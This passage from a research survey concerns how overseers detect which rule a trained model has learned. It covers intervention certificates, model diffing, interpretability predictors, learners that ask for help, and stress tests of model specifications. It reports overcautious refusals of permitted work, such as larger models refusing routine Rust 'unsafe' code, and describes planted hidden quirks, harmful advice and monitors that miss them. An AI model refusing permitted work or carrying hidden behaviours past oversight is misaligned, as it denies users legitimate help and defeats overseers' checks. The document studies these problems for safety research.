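At that point, provided the true system was among the original candidates, every survivor is guaranteed to give the same answers as the true system on every admissible intervention within the limit R, including those nobody carried out. Step 4 never removes the true system, because it always predicts its own answers. The true system is therefore one of the survivors, and since the survivors all agree with one another within the limit, they all agree with it. The tester can check the stopping condition without knowing which survivor is true. If the true system was not on the original list, there is no such guarantee.

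Suppose an overseer has four candidate descriptions of a robot. Each combines a stopping rule ("stops for people" or "stops for vests") with a passing rule ("passes pillars on the left" or "passes pillars on the right"). A volunteer behind a glass screen takes off a vest, and the robot still stops, which rules out both descriptions with the vest rule. The overseer then moves a pillar into the open, and the robot passes it on the left, which leaves one description. A contrastive stress test also changes one thing at a time, but somebody has to think of testing the vest. Here the overseer finds that test by looking at where the candidates disagree, though somebody still had to include both stopping rules among them.

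The set of all models that fit the data has long been called the version space. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes a family of methods that request labels only for inputs on which at least two of these models differ, known as the region of disagreement. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) trained several learners on the same data and requested the label of an input that split them evenly. In a game of guessing a number between 0 and 1, exact halving narrows the range about a thousandfold in ten questions, while with random questions the expected error falls only in inverse proportion to the number asked. But in their experiments with simple networks, Seung and colleagues drew inputs from the ordinary distribution until the committee disagreed. In the first warehouse, that search would never find a person without a vest. In the second, a committee of the earlier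 100 robots would ask about pillars first. Khanzadeh and colleagues instead construct inputs by intervention, and they stop when they meet a condition that carries a guarantee.

### Certificates for the digit networks

The red and green version is small enough to follow by hand. The log contains only small green digits and large red ones, so for each of the three digits it leaves four possibilities open:

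| What the network goes by | A small red digit | A large green digit |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Treats it as small | Treats it as large |
| Colour | Treats it as large | Treats it as small |
| Large only if both shape and colour indicate it | Treats it as small | Treats it as small |
| Large if either indicates it | Treats it as large | Treats it as large |

Three digits with four possibilities each give 64 candidates. A test with a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list, so no method is guaranteed to finish in fewer than six tests. The procedure never needed more than six to cover all 21 picture edits that change one or two features. Some of these tests have to change two features at once, because the network's answer gives no information about the left digit while the pointer selects the right digit.

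In the main experiment, hue varied continuously, so there were infinitely many candidates, and the researchers searched them with exact optimisation. They counted two candidates as different only if their output probabilities differed by more than 0.05. The true system in this audit was the network itself, and the candidates were descriptions of what the network bases its output on. A test therefore meant running the network on an edited picture, with no human labelling. The audited networks had a special design in which a separate part processed each digit and passed on a single number.

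The penalty for recolouring a digit was the change in hue, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the penalty for swapping it was 1. With a limit of 0.5 per intervention, which allows only recolouring, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per picture to cover about 212. Their total penalty was 4.0, compared with 33.9 for trying interventions at random until the same stopping condition held. With a limit of 1, the procedure needed about 38 interventions to cover 757.

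Khanzadeh and colleagues checked the certificates by running every admissible intervention. In 1,728 runs where the true description was among the candidates, they found no false certificate. Each certificate covers edits to only one picture, so an overseer has to repeat the work for each picture.

### When the true rule is not on the list

In three further networks, the researchers used two separate parts to process the pointer digit. One produced the number that, according to every candidate description, decided between left and right, while the other actually made the decision. Both used the pointer's hue and agreed on all the familiar pictures, so the log showed no sign of the second part.

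When the tests only edited pictures, the certificates were still correct, because some candidate described the network's behaviour accurately, though not its internal workings. When the tests could also set the pointer's number directly, no candidate was right. With a limit of 1, 97% of the runs ended with a false certificate and no warning. The procedure tests only predictions on which candidates differ, so it never tested their shared prediction that changing the number would redirect the network.

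The remedy is to add tests that ignore the candidates' disagreements. Twenty random checks exposed 69% of the false certificates, which left about 30% of all these runs with one that nobody had caught. If the survivors are wrong on a share ρ of the admissible interventions, then

number of random checks needed = ln(1/β) / ρ

gives a probability of 1 − β of finding at least one error. For a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 5% of interventions, the tester needs about 60 checks. For a fault that affects 0.1%, the share of people without vests in the second warehouse, the number is about 3,000.

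The overseer's test of the robot could fail in the same way. Suppose the robot actually stops for anything that moves, and everyone in the first building was walking. The robot stops when the volunteer walks past without a vest, so the test does not rule out "stops for people". But the robot would drive at someone standing still. None of the four descriptions predicts this, so the procedure would not test for it, while a random check might include a person standing still.

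### Equivalent within a range

An overseer can use part of this method without assuming anything about the true system. If no admissible intervention within the limit separates two robots, they behave alike on every input those interventions can produce. The choice between them therefore makes no difference on those inputs, whatever the company wants and whoever is affected. This is a sufficient condition for harmlessness that requires no judgement about values. When there are few enough admissible interventions, the overseer can check the condition by running both robots on all of them.

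The condition covers only the choice between the two robots. Two robots that both look for vests are equivalent too, and both are dangerous. The limit also measures distance from a familiar case, which may have little to do with what the robot will meet. Suppose a robot has stopped with all ten of its obstacle sensors lit, and any one of them would be enough to stop it. Its brake may also have jammed. To find out by testing, the overseer has to clear all ten sensors at once, so the separation cost of "jammed" and "not jammed" is ten. A certificate with a limit of nine would treat the two possibilities as equivalent, although a robot with a jammed brake can't move when the aisle clears. A mechanic could check the brake directly instead. Khanzadeh and colleagues use a similar example to prove that one verified fact can replace a test with an arbitrarily high separation cost.

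If an intervention separates two models, the overseer knows that they differ but not whether the difference is harmful. Taking off a vest and moving a pillar into the open each change one feature, so the separation cost is 1 both for models A and B and for models A and C. The procedure therefore gives no reason to test the vest first.

To choose between robots, the overseer takes the right answers from the company. At a pillar, the company answers "either side", which rules out neither A nor C. The two remain separable, so the procedure can't reach its stopping condition. The overseer can avoid this by counting left and right as the same answer, but only after learning that the company is indifferent.

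### How far the method extends to language models

*Controversial stimuli* (2019) used separating inputs to compare image-recognition networks. When two models disagree about an image, a person's answer counts against at least one of them. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, did the same with nine language models, all small by present standards. They asked 100 people which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter. On random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models predicted people's choices about equally well. The researchers then searched for pairs on which two models strongly disagreed, and these showed clear differences in how well the models predicted people's choices. In one pair, GPT-2 favoured "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" over a sentence about the causes of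 rust, while all ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust.

Golan and colleagues also constructed sentences by replacing words until two models made opposite predictions. This separated the models even further, and a weak model was often enough to expose a strong one's mistakes. But hardly anyone would write some of these sentences, such as "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", so a disagreement about them may never matter in use. The participants also had to choose one sentence even if they found both equally likely.

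*Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) proposes comparing instruction-following models by picking, from a large pool, the instructions on which each pair differs most. A further rule favours varied instructions, so that people don't judge the same kind of disagreement repeatedly. In a pool drawn from the second warehouse, such a rule might select a person without a vest after a few pillars.

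None of these searches can guarantee its result for a large language model, because nobody can list every rule the model might be following or every prompt it might receive. The number of tests is a smaller obstacle. When Khanzadeh and colleagues used six digits instead of three, the list of candidates grew from 64 to 4,096, but about 12 tests were enough. Each doubling of the list adds roughly one test, if the tests split the candidates well. Finding the tests can be much harder, because the computation grows exponentially in the worst case. The method also requires knowing in advance which features can influence which others. Testing a language model's internals would first require a way to locate the relevant features, which are usually spread over many units.

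A narrower use is more realistic. An overseer could list a few explanations for one behaviour (a model might refuse a request because it is dangerous or because it contains the word "poison") and choose a finite set of edits to the request. The certificate would cover those edits, provided one of the explanations was right and the model behaved in the test as it does in use. Because language models can give different answers to the same prompt, the overseer would have to compare how often each answer appears. Random checks would be essential, because a short list of explanations is likely to omit the true one.

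Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) let a language model propose the differences. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, they give an original model and a modified copy the same prompts. A third model describes how the answers differ, and a fourth tries to use that description to tell which model wrote new answers. The researchers keep only descriptions that pass a statistical test. After ten small edits to one model's stored facts, some about places such as Albania, the method showed that the model often brought up Albania and the Soviet Union when discussing unrelated topics.

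The method's findings depend on the prompts. Pope and colleagues compared a model with a copy trained to forget Harry Potter. They found no reliable difference across 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, but about ten reliable differences across 50 groups that asked for completions about people and other named subjects, mostly because the copy gave vaguer or less accurate answers. An overseer who used only the first set might have concluded that the two models were equivalent.

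Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared pairs of models on 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the clearest differences was that the newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%. That change is harmless for most users. In another pair, one model had learned to give risky financial advice, and the method detected harmful advice even though that difference appeared on only 3.4% of prompts.

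In a third pair, one model had been trained to assume that its user was a woman. Both methods the researchers tested missed this and instead identified shorter, less detailed answers as a difference. Few of the prompts could have revealed the assumption, and even on those the model rarely showed it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed it.

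## Predicting behaviour on new inputs from a model's internals

An overseer with access to a network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) could look directly for a hidden rule, such as the assumption that the user is a woman, even on familiar inputs where rival models give the same answers. The experiment with overlapping multiplication tables offers some precedent, since simple measures of a network's complexity predicted moderately well which table it had learned.

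### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j in a string of n. Two rules fit the training data:

equal count: o(n) = c(n)

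nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

The nesting rule adds that no bracket may close before one has opened.

| String | Equal count | Nesting | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | True | True | Yes |
| `()))` | False | False | Yes |
| `())(` | True | False | No |

Every model labelled at least 99% of familiar held-out strings correctly. On 1,000 off-distribution strings like the last one in the table, some models accepted nearly all of them and others rejected most. Models with one layer never learned nesting. Whether models with two or three layers learned it depended on the training settings and the seed.

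Eighteen of the one-layer models instead accepted an off-distribution string if it began with an opening bracket. This rule would have mislabelled half of the false strings in training, so a list of simple rules that fit the training data would leave it out. Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

To predict which rule a model would follow, the researchers looked at its attention heads. At each position in a string, a head divides a fixed amount of weight among the positions so far and passes on information from them in proportion. The researchers recorded the weights at the marker that ends the string, where the model gives its answer. They called a head hierarchical if its weights cleanly separated the positions that break the nesting rule, those where o(j) < c(j), from the others in at least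 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

They then predicted that any model with a hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule. A model counted as following the rule if it rejected more than half of the off-distribution strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head met this criterion. But only 68% of the models that met it had such a head, so the absence of one is weak evidence that a model won't follow the rule. The criterion was lenient, as only three transformers rejected every off-distribution string.

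The researchers next made predictions for held-out models. The score here is the chance that a randomly chosen nesting model is ranked above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | Score on new models with familiar training settings | Score on new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
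| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Looking inside a model helps when its developer hasn't already trained and tested many others with the same settings. This is usually the case for a developer who trains one large model once.

Internals also helped predict behaviour when the models differed essentially only in their seeds. Li and colleagues studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions. The training examples fit two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main clause's auxiliary verb, because the two verbs were always the same word. The rules differ on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the main auxiliary correctly puts "does" first and moving the first auxiliary puts "doesn't" first. Some models had an attention head that gave the main auxiliary more than 20% of its weight on most familiar sentences. Of these models, 76%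 mostly chose the correct verb on new sentences, and 85% of all the models that did so had such a head.

The bracket method worked because the relevant distinction is present in the familiar strings, though not in their labels. A string like `()))` includes positions that break the nesting rule, and a head either tracks those positions or doesn't. The warehouse recordings may work similarly. A vest and its wearer's face occupy different parts of the picture, so recordings from the first building might be enough to identify a robot that ignores everything except vests.

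### A pattern that works against its rule

Most of the hierarchical heads did not help the models follow the nesting rule. Li and colleagues found two main types. Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to positions that break the rule. Sign-matching heads do so only if the string's last position breaks the rule, and otherwise favour positions that don't break it. Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type.

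To test what the heads contribute, Li and colleagues forced every head in a model to spread its attention evenly. Models with violation-detecting heads then accepted more of the off-distribution strings, as expected if those heads help apply the nesting rule. Models with sign-matching heads rejected more of them. These models therefore followed the nesting rule more closely without the sign-matching pattern, even though its presence had predicted that a model would follow the rule. The researchers suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. In the question task, disabling the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

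A good predictor can therefore be a bad target for repair. An engineer who disabled a suspicious-looking head could strengthen the unwanted rule, and testing the repair on familiar inputs would reveal little of the harm. Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and off-distribution strings were weakly correlated (0.24).

### Following a known mechanism onto new inputs

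Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether individual answers would be right. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters. In one task, the model decides whether an item's price lies between two limits. A sound method has intermediate results, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. The researchers' best technique, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still uses such a result in the usual way:

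1. On familiar inputs, the researchers find the activations that carry the intermediate result.
2. They run the model on a new input and copy those activations.
3. They paste the copy into runs on several familiar inputs.
4. They count how often these runs produce the answer that the model gave to the new input. The more often they do, the more likely the answer is to be right.

The researchers then changed details that should not matter, such as writing prices in lira instead of dollars. They scored each technique by how often it ranked a right answer above a wrong one. On prices in lira, counterfactual simulation scored 0.86 and the model's own confidence scored 0.63. A classifier trained on the activations at the end of the prompt scored 0.96 on familiar prices but 0.63 on prices in lira. Counterfactual simulation was the best technique in eight of ten such tests.

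Predicting behaviour from a model's internals requires an account of how the model does the task, which Huang and colleagues took from earlier research. On an exam covering subjects from abstract algebra to international law, where they knew little beyond the multiple-choice format, these techniques predicted behaviour no better than the model's confidence did on familiar questions.

Misgeneralization could also pass the check. Suppose an overseer finds the activations in model B that seem to represent whether there is someone to stop for. When B encounters a person without a vest, these activations represent "there is nobody". If the overseer pastes them into familiar encounters, B drives on, as it did with the person. In its simplest form, the technique would rate B's decision as reliable, because B's mechanism is working as usual. The technique is better suited to detecting when a sound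 method breaks down than to detecting a method that was wrong from the start.

### Separate valleys in the loss surface

Before these studies, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a way to group models without identifying any mechanism. They compared copies of BERT that were fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another and that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Some copies took account of sentence structure. Others relied on shared words and ignored word order, so they tended to conclude from "the dog scared the cat" that the dog was scared by the cat.

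The researchers blended the weights of two copies, θ₁ and θ₂, in varying proportions and measured the error on familiar sentences:

blended weights = α × θ₁ + (1 − α) × θ₂, for α from 0 to 1

The error generally stayed low along the whole path between copies with the same strategy, but it rose in the middle of the path between copies with different strategies, as if they were in separate low-error regions. The region a copy was in predicted its strategy much better than the region's width did.

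The copies were not quite equally good, because the two groups also differed in accuracy on familiar sentences. Work on image classifiers has mostly found a single valley. The method also does not label the groups, so someone has to test a member of each to learn how that group behaves. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, connect these valleys with the internal patterns that Li and colleagues found, but warn that most studies of mechanisms examine one model, often at a single point in training.

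### Different internals, same behaviour

Networks can also differ internally while behaving identically. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to read six binary digits and track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. The task has only 64 possible inputs, and every network reached 100% accuracy, so no input in the task makes their answers differ.

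The researchers then looked for the smallest group of units that carried the answer. A group qualified if replacing its activations with those from another input made the network produce that other input's output more than 90% of the time. The smallest group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These differences don't matter to anyone who uses the networks for this task.

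Such counts can also exaggerate small differences, because a tiny change in success rate can move a group of components across the threshold. With a threshold of 95%, the number of attention heads one language model needed for a simple task went from two to three and back during the second half of its training.

Even a single network can have several valid explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to report whether exactly one of two inputs was true. The network was so small that they could list every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that might perform the task. Many circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and each had several consistent interpretations. The researchers also tested two different algorithms as explanations of the whole network, and both scored perfectly on the standard causal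 test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters also have many interchangeable circuits.

An overseer could therefore give two robots different descriptions just because the search happened to find different circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that comparing interpretations requires a fixed level of detail. If any level is allowed, two networks count as having the same interpretation whenever they behave alike.

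Internal differences still aren't safe to ignore, since models A and B also behave alike throughout the first warehouse. An internal difference is a reason for the overseer to run a test. For a limited set of inputs, a certificate of equivalence can show that the difference has no effect.

### How readable a rule is

Researchers often test inspection tools on models with a planted behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined whether success on such models predicts success elsewhere. They built 61 small language models with one of three harmless quirks: stating falsehoods about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk using seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

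One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers then trained 96 more models on answers from models that either had a quirk or were instructed to imitate one. For new models trained on answers from a model with a trained-in quirk, the oracle's success rate fell to 16.3%, although they showed the quirk about as often as their teacher models. The rate was also low, at 10.8%, when the researchers built the quirk into the model's normal preference training instead of adding it afterwards. Changing the order of the training data made little difference.

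A shortcut that a model picks up while learning its task is probably more like the quirks worked into normal training than those added afterwards. If so, an oracle finding nothing is only weak evidence that the model has no shortcut. The tools also generally did better when they could compare a model with a copy from before the quirk. There is no such copy of a robot that learned about vests while it learned to stop, and comparing it with robots from other seeds may not help, because they may share the shortcut.

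Interpretations can also be underspecified. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) imagines a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One of its neurons makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish. The model is biased if that neuron detects doctors, but not if it detects men. Both descriptions fit the training text, so the paper argues that an interpretation must also hold on shifted data. It cites a refusal feature that researchers identified in chat conversations but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Similarly, an overseer who finds a unit that responds to every worker in the first building can't tell whether it detects people or vests until they see how it responds to a picture of someone without a vest.

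Results for strong models are still modest. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) set up a competition to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad-level mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In early trials on an eight-billion-parameter model, a classifier trained on the model's activations was right 58% of the time (with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points), and one based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% (about 10 points).

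### Choosing tests and sorting models

Suppose the company trains 100 robots, half of which stop for people and half for vests. Suppose also that some internal sign of stopping for people is as reliable as the hierarchical heads were for brackets, which nobody has shown for robots. The overseer would then find the sign in about 35 robots, and one or two of those would still drive at a person without a vest. That is a far smaller share than the half expected from picking at random, but still too many for deployment. The overseer can put a dummy without a vest in front of each of the 35 and discard any robot that fails to stop.

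Inspection may help even more by prompting the dummy test. If it suggests that the robot's decisions depend mainly on the yellow part of the picture, the overseer may think to try a dummy without a vest. When inspection is used this way, a mistaken interpretation only wastes a test.

Sorting the robots by their probable rules would also shorten the list of disagreements. Models A, B and C disagree on 4,010 encounters, but these disagreements come from two differences between the models. If the overseer can identify both differences from the robots' internals and confirm each with a test, the company can answer two questions instead of reviewing 4,010 encounters.

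## Asking people and written rules what was meant

The company could settle both differences between its robots in one sentence, by saying that they must stop for every person and may pass pillars on either side. But someone has to notice the differences first. Researchers have tried to build learners that detect when their training leaves an answer open and then ask for it.

### Answering only when every candidate agrees

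*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a framework, KWIK, in which a learner responds to each input with an answer or "I don't know". Inputs can arrive in any order, even one that an opponent has chosen. If the learner declines to answer, it sees the right answer. If it gives an answer that is off by more than a set margin, the whole run counts as a failure. The chance of failure must stay below a chosen limit, and the number of times the learner declines must stay below a bound.

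For a finite list of candidate rules and error-free answers, one simple algorithm is enough:

1. The learner keeps every rule that fits the answers so far.
2. If all the remaining rules agree on an input, it gives their answer.
3. If they disagree, it says "I don't know", sees the right answer, and deletes every rule that got the input wrong.

Each question removes at least one rule, so a learner with N candidates asks at most N − 1 questions. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar owner who wants to predict fights. A fight breaks out whenever a certain instigator is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 regulars, there are about a million possible groups of guests but only 380 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner can learn to predict every fight with at most 379 questions.

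Because the inputs can come from anywhere, the guarantee also covers off-distribution inputs. "Stop for people" and "stop for vests" would both fit the data from the first warehouse, and a KWIK robot would ask what to do when it first encountered a person without a vest, instead of driving on.

The pillars cause the same problem here as in the tests by intervention. If each candidate rule also specifies a side, the company's answer "either" eliminates none of them, so the robot asks again at every pillar, which is the kind of irrelevant question Soares worried about. The bound of N − 1 doesn't apply because it assumes one right answer for each input.

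The company can avoid this if the candidates describe what it accepts instead of what the robot does. Three possibilities for pillars (only left, only right, or either) and two for stopping then make six candidates. One question about a pillar and one about a person without a vest are enough to choose among them.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues turned Soares's open problem into a research programme called "inductive ambiguity identification". They wanted a system that makes no significant mistakes after a certain period, so a method that is right 95% of the time would not be enough. KWIK learning offers roughly this guarantee, but they saw two obstacles to using it for highly capable systems.

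Efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple classes of rules. Li and colleagues considered a rule that requires certain features, out of n, to all be present. A learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong may need to ask on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. With 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million questions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies learners that may make some mistakes in exchange for asking fewer questions. Allowing some mistakes is sensible at the pillars but not around people, whom a mistake could hurt.

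The other obstacle is realizability, the assumption that the true rule is among the learner's candidates. The certificates of Khanzadeh and colleagues also required it. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk on the same programme, gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of house cats and dogs. People know that wild cats are cats, but the classifier may not be able to infer this from the pictures. A KWIK learner would ask about a wild cat only if its candidates disagreed about wild cats.

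### An imitator that asks with the leftover probability

A person may act differently on two occasions in the same situation, so a learner that deletes a rule after one wrong prediction could delete the best description of that person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for demonstrators who act partly at random. It holds many models of the demonstrator, each of which gives a probability to every action, and it weights them by how well they have predicted the demonstrator's choices so far. It then takes seriously only the top models. A model belongs to this group if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the developer chooses. The imitator acts by this rule:

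probability of taking action a = the lowest probability that any top model gives to a

probability of asking = 1 − the sum of these lowest probabilities over all actions

When the imitator asks, the demonstrator chooses the action. In an invented example, a robot learns from a human driver and has two top models of that driver:

| Situation | First model | Second model | What the imitator does |
|---|---|---|---|
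| Pillar, early in learning | Left 70%, right 30% | Left 40%, right 60% | Left 40%, right 30%, asks 30% |
| Pillar, later | Left 50%, right 50% | Left 50%, right 50% | Left 50%, right 50%, never asks |
| Person without a vest | Stops | Drives on | Always asks |

The imitator treats pillars and people differently, which the measures of disagreement could not do. A driver who doesn't mind which side of a pillar to pass on will use both, and once the models have learned this, they no longer disagree and the robot stops asking. The models still disagree when the robot faces a person without a vest, so it asks. But a driver who is undecided and picks at random would look the same as one who is indifferent.

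Cohen and colleagues illustrate the rule with an assistant at a travel agency that recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The assistant starts with about half a million models of the human agent, and a client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their taste. At one point, the top models gave a particular recommendation probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the assistant made it unaided with the lowest probability, 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the assistant asked the human agent for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

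Cohen and colleagues proved that if the true model has a starting weight of w, it remains among the top models forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. If w is 0.001 and α is 0.00001, that probability is at least 99%. As long as the true model remains among the top models, the imitator's behaviour converges to the demonstrator's, and events that would be extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. This guarantee applies even where nothing restarts after a failure, while earlier guarantees for imitation applied only to settings that do restart, such as a simulator that supplies a new car after each crash.

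The guarantee about questions is weaker than it sounds. The probability of asking falls towards zero, in the sense that

expected sum, over all steps, of (probability of asking)³ ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

where A is the number of possible actions. With two actions and the values above, the right-hand side is about 5 × 10¹⁹. That is finite, but it tells a company nothing useful about how often its robots will ask for help. The travel assistant did far better than its own bound. The proof also assumes realizability, which Cohen and colleagues admit is infeasible in many settings.

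The imitator is cautious because it uses the lowest probability. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its models, so if both models in the table had equal weight, it would drive on half the time when it met a person without a vest. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that averaging is a problem when developers use an imitator to keep a reinforcement learner close to human behaviour. In a new situation, the averaging imitator still gives some probability to actions that the person would never take, and the learner can exploit this. The asking imitator avoids the problem in theory, but it needs too much computation to run exactly, so nobody has yet been able to test it in practice.

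Later theory has extended the approach from imitation to avoiding disasters. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an agent is scored on its chance of getting through every step without a catastrophe. It comes close to its mentor's score while its rate of questions falls to zero. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone if its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and asks for help otherwise. For the robot, much would depend on how the company measured distance, since taking off a vest changes only a small part of the picture. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) studies an agent that returns control to a mentor when its uncertainty signals risk. The paper proves that this agent will not cause any given simple kind of event before a mentor has.

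All these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so if the mentor tends to drive too close to wheelchairs, the agent may too.

### Asking after the mistake

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking would help the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the far right, and a second, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with a randomly placed coin, and the mentor chose its next move whenever the first agent's uncertainty passed a threshold.

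The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty, all based on the probabilities the agent gave to its possible moves. With each measure, the agent reached the coin more often than it did without help, even when it rarely asked for help. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It seldom asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was the only thing that had changed since training.

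They next tried an anomaly detector, a program that flags images unlike those from training. It worked better, especially when it used the agent's internal activations instead of the raw image. But an agent that asked at random moments did about as well as the best of these methods and clearly better than the uncertainty measures, probably because some of its requests came early enough to be useful.

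To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the new levels to decide when the mentor should take over. Both far outperformed every other method. The controller that received the raw image called in the mentor 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that received only the agent's activations called in the mentor less often when a coin was visible (6.1%) than when none was (13.4%). It had learned to do so near ledges, where coins often were. This suggests that the agent's activations didn't represent the coin at all, which fits the earlier finding that the critic's estimates hardly depended on whether a coin was visible.

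The agent was uncertain about its next move but had only one candidate for the goal. A KWIK learner considering both "reach the coin" and "reach the wall" would have asked the mentor as soon as the two goals required different moves. Methods that produce rival goals, such as ACE, could supply these candidates. The mentor's help was also limited because Trinh and colleagues used each answer for only one move, so the agent learned nothing from it and could make the same mistake on the next level.

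### Rules written in advance

Developers of language models can't answer questions during every conversation, so they write many of their answers beforehand in documents called constitutions or model specifications. If models trained on one of these documents behave differently from each other, the document may be at fault. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used disagreement between models to look for these faults.

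The researchers began with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that could not fully satisfy both values, then two variants in which the user already leaned towards one of the values. One request was for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its computing costs, with no caveats. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, they had more than 410,000 scenarios.

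Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each scenario and value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and then the researchers had each real answer matched to a point on the scale. The disagreement score is

D(x, M) = the larger, over the two values, of the standard deviation of the scores that the models in M received

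If half the models score 6 on one value and half score 3, the standard deviation is 1.5, which is the threshold for high disagreement. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification, the only detailed one that was public at the time. Three models from different companies judged the answers, and an answer failed if most of them rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios on which they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those on which they disagreed least. One might expect the opposite, since more varied answers should make it more likely that at least one is acceptable.

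When very different answers all fail, the specification may leave no acceptable answer, making A(x), the set of behaviours that the principal accepts, empty. In one scenario, providing some risky information broke the safety rules, while refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions. But five failures don't prove that A(x) is empty, because a sixth answer might have passed. Difficult or sensitive requests could also cause both disagreement and failure, even if the document doesn't contradict itself.

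The judges were also unreliable. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. If one judge's objection had been enough to fail an answer, the 9.7% would have been 49.4%. Many of the disagreements came from different readings of the rules. For example, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and one model supplied it. One judge passed the answer because it contained nothing false, and another failed it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate.

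Some disagreements were ordinary mistakes. For example, several larger models refused to write code with Rust's "unsafe" feature, a routine part of that programming language, while smaller versions recognised the request as harmless. Other problems produced no disagreement. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification told them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. A search for disagreement alone would have missed this conflict, just as comparing seeds would have missed the CoinRun agents' shared failure.

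### Permitted or never decided?

In another scenario, a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe, but the judges passed every answer, including those that only refused. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the specification lacks the detail to separate good answers from poor ones.

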